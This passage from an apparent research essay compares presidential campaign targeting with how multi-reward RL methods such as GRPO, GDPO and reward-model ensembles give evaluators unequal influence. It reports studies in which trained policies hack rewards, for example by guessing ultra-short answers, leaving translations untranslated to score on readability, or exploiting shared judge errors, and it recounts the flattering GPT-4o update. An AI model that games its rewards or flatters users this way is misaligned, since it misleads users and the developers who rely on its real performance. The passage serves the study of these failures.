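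### Where the money went, 1952–2024

A study of battleground states risks circular reasoning if it defines them as the states where campaigns spent most. The political scientist Daron Shaw and two coauthors avoided this by using the campaigns' own lists of target states, which they found in presidential libraries and other archives. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How the campaigns battle for electoral college victory*, Shaw gave the share of each party's advertising money that went to battlegrounds.

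| Party | 1952–1972 | 1976–2000 | 2004–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| Democrats | 31% | 54% | 63% |

In the earliest period, the Democrats spent almost as much in states that leaned Republican (30%) as in battlegrounds. The winner-take-all rule was already in place, but campaigns had less consistent information about which states to target. To concentrate on decisive voters, an optimizer therefore needs both an incentive to do so and a way to find out who they are.

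By 2024, presidential campaigning was heavily concentrated in a few states. FairVote, an electoral reform group, counted 261 events by the presidential and vice-presidential candidates between the party conventions and Election Day. Seven states hosted 94% of them, and 32 states had none (Otis, *Presidential campaign events in 2024*, 2024). Advertising followed the same pattern. The table shows ad spending in those seven states after President Biden left the race on July 21, from AdImpact's *Cycle in Review 2023-2024* (2024). The amounts per electoral vote are calculated from AdImpact's figures.

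| State | Electoral votes | Presidential advertising ($ million) | Per electoral vote ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 513 | 27 |
| Michigan | 15 | 358 | 24 |
| Georgia | 16 | 283 | 18 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 229 | 23 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 210 | 13 |
| Arizona | 11 | 192 | 17 |
| Nevada | 6 | 110 | 18 |

These states had 17% of the electoral votes and attracted about 79% of the $2.4 billion that advertisers spent on the race in those months. Florida had 30 electoral votes, more than any of them. Advertisers spent $371 million there in the 2020 general election but had spent only $4 million by November 1, 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *More than $10 billion has been spent on ads in the 2024 election* (2024). Florida had become less likely to be decisive, though its voting weight had hardly changed.

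Campaigns concentrate their effort even though it achieves little. Shaw put the effect of advertising and appearances at one or two percentage points of the vote. Some visits did harm, such as Dick Cheney's in 2000 and 2004, which mobilized at least as many Democrats as Republicans. Campaigns compare returns per dollar across states, so states with small returns can still attract most of the money if returns elsewhere are even smaller.

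Campaigns that focus on decisive states must still choose which voters to court there. In *Turning Out the Base*, Chen and Reeves examined campaign visits by county in 2008 and found that John McCain's campaign favored Republican strongholds, while Barack Obama's went beyond Democratic ones. The swing-voter model can therefore describe which states campaigns choose, while the core-supporter model describes some of their choices within those states.

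### Public spending follows the pattern less clearly

Presidents who want to win decisive states could also send them more federal money. Earlier studies found signs of this in the New Deal programs of the 1930s, but Larcinese and colleagues report that those results were extremely sensitive to the choice of specification. Most such studies also estimated the number of swing voters from past election results, which can bias the answers because spending can affect how people vote.

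Larcinese and colleagues used surveys to measure how many voters in each of 48 states called themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents in 2000, then compared these shares with federal spending in 2001. One of the surveys had 81,208 respondents. States with many independents did not receive more money, and neither did closely divided states. With a single year of data, they couldn't rule out the effects of other differences between states, but they found much the same in a companion study of 1978 to 2002.

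The evidence is clearer where presidents have more direct control. Strömberg cites studies of thousands of disaster declarations that found a bias toward battleground states after 1988, when a new law expanded the president's authority to make them. Tariffs in 2018 also favored industries concentrated in politically competitive areas. Congress, by contrast, decides where most federal money goes, and its members have their own voters to please.

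Even where government policy favors swing states, it does so much less than campaigns do. In their study of trade policy, Ma and McLaren estimate that the US political process treats a voter in a non-swing state as worth 77% as much as one in a swing state. In 2024, by contrast, the other states received, on average, less than 2% as many campaign events per person as the seven swing states, which had a little under a fifth of the population. Campaigns can therefore distribute their effort very unequally even when the difference in how well government serves people is fairly modest. For a trained policy, the corresponding distinction is between how much an evaluator influences training and how good the final responses are by that evaluator's standards.

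### Why pay for more votes than a majority?

A vote buyer with a rival may pay for more votes than it needs. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who bribe legislators one after the other. Suppose a proposal needs three of five votes, the legislators have no preference of their own, and the second buyer will spend up to $60 to defeat it. If the first buyer pays only three legislators, all three are pivotal. The second buyer needs to win back just one, so each must receive $60, for a total of $180. If the first buyer pays all five, the second must win back three, so $20 each is enough, for a total of $100.

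A policy in training usually has no rival, but it can still benefit from winning more approvals than a bare majority when raters' verdicts are unpredictable. If two of three raters each approve with probability 0.9, raising the third's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about seven percentage points to the chance of a majority. If the first two each approve with probability 0.99, the same increase adds less than one point. A vote buyer with a determined rival needs extra votes even when voters are predictable.

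### Which predictions apply to a trained policy?

How unevenly campaigns treat voters depends on the voting rule. Policies should show a similar dependence on how judgments are combined, because a policy's reward also reflects how pivotal and how responsive each evaluator is. In *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, Gordon and Hartmann estimated a model of campaign advertising and then replaced the Electoral College with a direct national vote. Every state then received some advertising, and the candidates favored places where it was cheap. When Gordon and Hartmann also removed price differences, the candidates spread their attention uniformly. Taking the mean of evaluators' judgments resembles a direct vote, while cutoffs and majority verdicts should produce a more uneven distribution, as the winner-take-all rule does.

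Better polling helped campaigns ignore more states. Similarly, when evaluators are more predictable, fewer of them have a real chance of being decisive, so a policy should ignore more of them.

A campaign knows the voting rule and can calculate which voters matter before it spends anything, whereas a policy learns only from the rewards of responses it has already produced. Suppose an improvement that would win over the decisive rater appears in 1% of responses, and training samples 16 responses to each prompt. About 85% of the time, none of the 16 will contain the improvement, so those updates can't reward it directly. Policies may therefore behave more like the poorly informed campaigns of the 1950s than like those of 2024, at least until training has sampled enough responses with such improvements.

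Budgets make an even larger difference. A candidate who spends a day in Pennsylvania can't spend it in Arizona, but a policy that learns to explain something more clearly can please every evaluator at once. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its reference model, but it doesn't divide that movement among evaluators.

In the earlier example, three raters approve with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their influences under majority rule are 0.045, 0.205 and 0.045. A campaign with a small budget would spend it all on the middle rater if all three cost the same to persuade. If a policy can improve its responses separately by each rater's standards, a gradient step improves them for all three, though about a fifth as fast for the outer two. If the raters' standards conflict, a change can raise the reward even when it makes the response worse for each outer rater by twice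 as much as it improves it for the middle one. Neglect by a policy therefore depends on conflict between evaluators as well as on unequal influence, whereas campaign data alone would suggest that unequal influence is enough.

Campaigns can also send different messages to different groups. A policy can do this only if it has cues about who will judge its response. Campaigns can't keep their audiences fully separate, though. In the model from *Matching Pennies on the Campaign Trail*, a study of US Senate races, candidates' incentive to court more extreme supporters depends on how profitable it is for the media to report what they say.

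A safe state usually stays safe for a whole campaign, but a rater's influence can vary from prompt to prompt. A rater who always joins a comfortable majority on factual questions may cast the deciding vote on questions of tone. The policy may then neglect a rater on only some kinds of prompt, and an average score across all prompts could hide this.

The core-supporter model applies only in part. Members of a panel normally can't abstain, so a policy gains nothing by mobilizing them. Users can choose whether to leave feedback, so if the reward counts positive ratings, a policy can gain by getting satisfied users to rate more often. Dixit and Londregan's condition about delivering benefits has a broader counterpart here, because a model may already be better at satisfying some evaluators than others before this training begins. For example, it may have seen far more text in the style they prefer.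 If small changes to the policy are enough to raise those evaluators' scores, training may favor them even when other evaluators are more often pivotal.

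## Why do equally weighted evaluators pull unequally during training?

Evaluators with equal weights can differ in influence because some evaluators' scores change more than others' when the policy changes. Many current training algorithms update the policy by comparing the scores of several responses to the same prompt. An evaluator that gives all of those responses nearly the same score hardly affects the comparison, whatever its weight.

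### How GRPO turns several scores into one signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. With several evaluators, it usually works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, for example eight.
2. Each evaluator scores every response, and the algorithm adds up each response's scores.
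3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean total from each total.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

The outcome, $A$, multiplies the policy-gradient update and is the same for every token in the response. As Lambert notes, $A$ depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group, which is why developers often sample many responses per prompt.

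Suppose two equally weighted evaluators score four responses. Their scores are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first evaluator and 1 for the second.

| Response | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Total | Signal $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.63 |

Response 2 gets the first evaluator's higher score and the second's lower one, and training makes it more likely. Response 4 has the opposite pattern and becomes less likely.

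Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general rule. For a large group, the correlation between evaluator $i$'s scores and the training signal is

$$\mathrm{corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the evaluator's own scores and $\sigma$ is the spread of the totals. If the evaluators are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. In the example, $\sigma = \sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16$, so the correlations are 0.95 for the first evaluator and 0.32 for the second. Squaring them shows that the first evaluator accounts for 90% of the variance in the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation in the last step doesn't cause this imbalance. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that step, and the same formula applies to it.

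If an evaluator gives every response the same score, subtracting the mean removes its contribution to the training signal. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows in its analysis of GRPO that a pass/fail evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that pass. This is 0.5 when half the responses pass, 0.3 when 90% pass and 0.1 when 99% pass. If two independent, equally weighted evaluators pass 50% and 99% of responses, their correlations with the training signal are 0.98 and 0.20.

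The second evaluator is close to saturation, meaning that nearly all of the policy's responses already get its top score. Its loss of influence does little harm, since the policy has learned what the evaluator rewards. But an evaluator that passes only 1% of responses has the same small spread and influence, even though the policy has learned almost nothing from it.

The spread of a judge's scores can also overstate its influence. If the scores vary at random, they correlate with the training signal but favor no kind of response consistently, so they slow training without steering it. Ichihara and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 options and three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. All three rewards favored the same options on average, so this result is better evidence that noise hampers learning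 than that a policy sacrifices one evaluator for another.

### Evaluators that agree strengthen each other

The covariances in the formula matter when evaluators agree. With three uncorrelated evaluators of equal spread, each has a correlation of 0.58 with the signal. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the correlation each has with the signal rises to 0.84, and the third's falls to 0.47.

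In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools and estimated how much of the variance in the weighted sum of rewards would come from overlap between them. The estimates were 34% with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. The rewards overlapped mainly by design, because a response earned nothing for format, length or structure unless it also earned a positive reward for accuracy.

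Removing the overlap between rewards can also train the policy against one of them. Olaleye and colleagues tried whitening, which turns correlated rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening gives the lower-weighted reward a negative effective weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a math experiment where the two rewards were nearly identical, the policy therefore learned to do worse on the lower-weighted one, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

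### Translations that were easy to read but wrong

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese to test whether an evaluator with a small spread gets neglected. One reward, BLEURT, measured accuracy, and the other measured readability. Readability scores had a consistently larger spread than BLEURT scores in the training runs they plotted. They compared GRPO with their own method, which divides each evaluator's scores by that evaluator's spread before adding them. In the example with four responses, their method gives both evaluators a correlation of 0.71 with the signal, and responses 2 and 4 get a signal of zero.

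These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with another language model judging the overall quality of the translations:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Separate normalization | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

Under GRPO, the model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by leaving the text in English. When Ichihara and colleagues trained it to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 15% to 69% under GRPO but fell to 6% under separate normalization.

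This comes close to the test needed to show learned neglect. Accuracy fell when its reward had little influence, and a second run that changed the rewards' relative influence prevented the fall. The rewards' unequal spread was one cause. Another was that the readability measures gave high scores to text in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese output reduced wrong-language text to about 1% of outputs, and the GRPO-trained model then beat the untrained one in 72% of comparisons.

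Giving evaluators equal influence doesn't resolve conflicts between them either. In another experiment, one reward model tended to score long answers higher, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first score and lowered the second. With separate normalization, both scores stayed close to their starting values.

### Different judgments can produce the same signal

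Adding the scores before normalizing them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study, illustrates this with two responses and two pass/fail evaluators. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO produces signals of −0.71 and 0.71 (with $n-1$ in the standard deviation). It produces the same signals for totals of 0 and 2, although the better response now satisfies both evaluators instead of one, and for totals of 1 and 2.

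Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 2 now give signals of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. GDPO then rescales the signals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

Finer scores don't remove the problem. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models at Apple to describe images, using continuous scores for correctness, completeness and language quality. They prove that, for a given set of competing responses, GRPO's signal for each response depends only on its total score. An accurate but clumsy description therefore gets the same signal as a fluent but incomplete one if their totals match.

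Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use. The format reward was either 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

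They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the signals for totals of 0 and 1 differ from those for 0 and 2, but the model never learned the required format, and 0% of its responses were correctly formatted. The difference in scale is a likely reason. When a group's responses tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division enlarges the format difference to the usual size. Without it, a one-point difference on such prompts is small next to differences of up to six points on others.

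### Lowering the weight of an easy reward often changes little

Spread describes the signal at one moment in training, but over a whole run, how hard each reward is to earn also matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on competition math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

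Lowering the weight of the length reward, a seemingly obvious remedy, clearly relaxed the length limit only at the lowest weight tested, 0.25. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers kept the weight for correctness at 1 and reduced the weight for length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on problems from AIME, an American math competition, changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method.

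Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. A response then earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. The table shows results on AIME for the same model.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
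| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a separate length reward, both methods left the model less accurate on these problems than before training. Only GDPO with a conditional reward made it more accurate. The effect of lowering the length reward's weight also became more predictable, since each reduction then allowed more long responses.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the same failure. Math answers were rewarded for being correct and for being shorter than 200 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone solved 63% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it learned to guess, with responses averaging nine tokens, and solved 22%. Normalizing the rewards separately also gave 22%, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave 21%.

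Li and colleagues also prove that GRPO converges on the easier reward in a simplified model, even if the policy at first favors the harder one. In this model, one action always earns the easy reward, while the other sometimes fails to earn the hard one. The first action therefore has the higher expected total if the aggregation rule treats the two rewards alike.

Reducing the weight on brevity helps so little partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and two are short. The division cancels the weight, so the short ones get a signal of 1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.1.

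The other detail explains why a policy may not recover once it has learned to guess. At that point brevity is saturated, so it should no longer affect the signal, but its influence returns as soon as a response departs from the habit. Consider seven short wrong answers and one long correct one. With equal weights each response earns one point, so every signal is zero and training does nothing to favor the correct answer. Separate normalization doesn't help, because the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel. (Liu, Dong and colleagues present a three-response case of this kind as one that GDPO can distinguish, but the scores cancel there too.)

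Li and colleagues also propose making the easy reward conditional. In their settings, a wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. A model trained this way solved 58% of the problems, with responses 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. This agrees with the NVIDIA result, although the second reward was artificial and the length limit was severe. Both remedies require designers to decide which reward comes first, which is easy with correctness and brevity but much harder with a panel of raters of equal standing.

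### Moving weight away from saturated criteria

The same problem arises with rubrics, which have many more criteria. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that easy criteria, such as fluency or correct format, reach high scores early in training, while harder ones remain unmet. Fixed weights keep rewarding small differences on the easy criteria. In one example, a prompt asked for first-person role play, and fixed weights gave a high rank to a fluent, detailed response that ignored this instruction.

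Their method estimates how saturated each criterion is and adjusts the weights during training. The saturation $P_k$ is the average score on criterion $k$ as a share of the maximum, with higher-reward responses counting more in the average. The new weight is

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights shift. The method then rescales the weights so that their sum stays the same. With $\gamma = 2$, the value Huang and colleagues used, a criterion at 50% of its maximum gets about 25 times as much weight as an equally important one at 90%.

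They trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks. Focal Reward beat the best fixed rule in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.38 to 2.50 points depending on the model. One rival rule, which concentrated on the lowest-scoring criterion, did worse than equal weights for all three models, by 2.9 to 4.2 points on average, so focusing on weak criteria doesn't always help.

Huang and colleagues sorted the criteria by the untrained model's scores to see where the gains came from. On general prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.24 out of 10 on hard criteria before training, 5.24 after training with fixed weights and 5.71 after training with Focal Reward. Across three models and two domains, Focal Reward raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 percentage points over fixed weights and changed the pass rate on easy criteria by less than one point.

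Fixed weights thus slowed progress on hard criteria without stopping it, which is a milder effect than learned neglect. The benefit of reweighting seems to come from adjusting the weights during training. When Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once and froze them, the average score on the general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with ordinary equal weights and 2.6 points below the full method.

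Separate normalization, by contrast, amplifies rare failures on a nearly saturated criterion. If seven of eight responses pass and one fails, the failing response gets a normalized score of −2.65, because dividing by the small spread enlarges its difference from the mean. The criterion has no effect only if all eight pass. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) therefore adds a saturation factor to GDPO that reduces the weight of nearly saturated criteria. Which treatment is better depends on how serious a failure is. Amplifying one failure in eight makes more sense when that response gives dangerous medical advice than when it contains an awkward sentence.

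### Equalizing influence can make rankings worse

A judge may also separate good responses from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this separation the criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$. It is the judge's average score for responses that truly satisfy the criterion, minus its average score for those that don't. With equal weights, satisfying a criterion with twice the gain adds twice as much to the reward.

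The gain helps explain where an evaluator's spread comes from. If a share $\theta_k$ of responses satisfies the criterion, then

$$\sigma_k^2 = \Delta_k^2\,\theta_k(1 - \theta_k) + \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon_k)$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the residual, the part of the score that the truth about the criterion doesn't explain. A criterion can therefore have a large spread because the judge is decisive, because responses are evenly divided, or because the judge is erratic.

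Fan and colleagues divide the reward difference between two responses, $i$ and $j$, into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B + G + E$$

$B$ is the reward difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria response $i$ satisfies than response $j$. $G$ comes from the unequal gains, and $E$ contains the residuals. Suppose three criteria have gains of 36, 14 and 10. Response $i$ satisfies the second and third, and response $j$ satisfies only the first. With an average gain of 20, $B$ is $20/3$, or about 6.7. But $G$ is about −10.7, so without residuals the reward is four points higher for $j$, even though it satisfies fewer criteria.

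Fan and colleagues measured this on a dataset with known answers, using a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when $G$ favored the better response and 86.44% when $G$ favored the worse one.

Giving all criteria the same gain made the rankings worse, though one would expect it to improve them. The researchers used the true answers to rescale each criterion's scores so that satisfied responses averaged 1 and unsatisfied ones averaged 0. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, and on a second dataset from 14.87% to 12.39%. The rescaling removes $G$ but divides each residual by the criterion's gain, so it magnifies errors on the criteria where the judge separates satisfied from unsatisfied responses least clearly. For example, if two criteria both have residuals of about 4 points, the rescaled residual is 0.2 for a criterion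 with a gain of 20 but 0.8 for one with a gain of 5.

Limiting extreme scores worked better. Fan and colleagues divide the scores for each group of responses into a low and a high cluster, then clip them to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.22%. Using the clipped scores as the reward in GRPO raised a model's score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while the unclipped scores raised it to 45.8.

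Unequal influence may partly reflect how reliably a judge can check each criterion, so it is not always a defect. In that case, forcing equal influence gives more influence to the judge's mistakes. Separate normalization carries a similar risk because it can enlarge a small spread that is mostly noise.

### Criteria scored by one judge are not independent raters

In the studies of rubrics, a single language model scores every criterion, so one flaw in that model can affect many scores. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. The judge GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In training runs with each of these judges, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. A policy can exploit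 such an error on every criterion it affects, and changing the criteria's weights cannot remove the error.

A criterion such as "no more than 4,000 tokens" has a correct verdict, and a policy that meets it has nothing more to learn from it. A human rater weighs many qualities together and may never be fully satisfied, so saturation may be rarer with a panel of people. When two raters disagree, there may also be no correct answer to measure a gain or a residual against.

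The GRPO formula applies to human raters whenever each rater's score enters the sum separately. But to infer that a policy neglects some raters, researchers would need several raters' scores for the same responses throughout training. They would have to measure how much each rater's scores vary, how much of that variation is noise, and how strongly the raters agree. If a single reward model has already merged the raters' judgments, the variation in each rater's scores no longer enters the calculation separately, and any imbalance arises when developers fit that model.

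### The GPT-4o update

Different sources of judgment competed in a deployed product, the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that "in aggregate, these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favor agreeable responses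 and had probably amplified the shift.

If OpenAI's algorithm behaves like GRPO, adding a reward should weaken the primary signal's influence, as OpenAI reported. Under GRPO's formula, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same weight and spread lowers the first reward's correlation with the combined signal from 1 to 0.71, even though the first reward's weight stays the same. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and attributed the effect to the combined changes, not to the feedback reward alone. It published neither the weights nor the separate reward scores, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the primary signal lost or why.

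OpenAI also missed the problem in its checks before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The company went ahead partly because a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, based on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward.

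## Does training against several reward models satisfy all of them?

Training against several reward models is in one way simpler than training against several criteria, because developers usually fit all the models to the same preference data. The models are all meant to estimate the same preferences, so when they disagree about a response, at least one is wrong. Developers hope the models make different mistakes, so that a response that exploits one model's mistake won't score well with the others.

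### Five reward models that differ only by chance

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this idea for RLHF on language models. As in the 2022 work on overoptimization, a gold reward model labeled the comparisons. This one had 7 billion parameters. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five proxy reward models on the same resulting data, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

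The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. In best-of-n selection with clean labels, none of these rules led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. With noisy labels, using the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but using either of the two conservative rules did not. All three rules still did better than a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

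Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient algorithm than GRPO, was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the gold score. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a coefficient of 0.1.

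All three rules used the same five reward models, and the rules rank responses differently only where the models disagree. The mean's failure in best-of-n selection must therefore have come from responses that some models rated much higher than others did.

### One generous member can steer a mean

Suppose all five members score an ordinary response zero. The table shows three other responses the policy might produce. The variance penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. It also uses their definition of variance, which divides by the number of members.

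| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits one member's error | 5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.82 | −0.5 |
| Exploits a shared error | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The response that exploits one member's error has a higher mean score than an ordinary response, although four of the five members correctly rate it lower. All five members have equal weight, but the score from the member that overrates it moves ten times as far as each of the others. If training reinforced such responses, the combined reward would rise while four members' scores fell, which is learned neglect. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The variance penalty prevents it only if the penalty is large enough;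 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the response would still have a combined reward of 0.12.

When the policy was trained against the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy exploited whichever members overestimated the reward. But growing variance doesn't show that any member's score fell. The variance would grow by the same amount whether four members lost half a point and the fifth gained five, or four gained one point and the fifth gained 6.5.

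### Members with different pretraining

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model are likely to share some of its mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* by repeating the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which produced 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to their source.

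The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. On the Reddit task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different best responses from a set of 16 more than half the time.

The study also found that when one reward model chose the best of n responses, models with different pretraining scored those choices significantly lower than it did, and using larger models did not eliminate the difference. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank new responses. A policy trained to satisfy one reward model may therefore not satisfy another, even if both are similarly accurate on the original data.

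Combining five reward models helped, especially if their pretraining differed. For Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n selection with the mean of the largest models' scores. A still larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy in 90% of cases for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single models.

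Reinforcement learning gave less favorable results. The larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Another language model, not trained on the same preference data, detected more of this overoptimization than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can share the ensemble's mistakes and make training look more successful than it was.

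### When every member approves

The ensembles did not prevent some changes at all. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured faithfulness to the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries are less likely to contain errors.

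Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every member approved of these habits. They compared the ensemble's policy with policies trained against each member alone, and both kinds wrote much longer summaries. The evidence on lists is less clear, because they report a rise to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. The other two may have favored lists less strongly.

A policy that exploits an error shared by all the reward models gets higher scores from every one of them. The harm falls on the people whose preferences the models were supposed to predict. The longer summaries are therefore evidence of reward hacking, but not that the policy optimized for only some of its evaluators.

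Each member's average score for responses from the policy trained on the whole panel would show whether that policy neglects some members, but the two studies' main results don't include these scores. Coste and colleagues plot the combined reward, the gold score and the variance among members. Eisenstein and colleagues compare the ensemble's policy with policies trained on single members, which shows what each member rewards by itself but not how it rates the ensemble's policy. The strongest evidence for neglect is therefore indirect. With noisy labels, training on the mean of the members' scores failed in conditions where training on the minimum of the same members' scores did not.

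### More members do not remove a shared bias

A 2026 theorem describes what happens as an ensemble grows. It starts from a known result about the KL-penalized objective, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, so an error in the reward also affects the policy exponentially.

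In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a study from Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) suppose that developers draw $n$ reward models independently from some distribution, for example by repeating the same training procedure with new seeds. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over infinitely many such draws. They prove that the true quality achieved by training on the mean of the $n$ models approaches the quality achieved by training on $\bar r$, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training on a large enough ensemble is therefore as good as training on the true reward if $\bar r$ equals the true reward, but it converges on a biased policy if $\bar r$ is biased.

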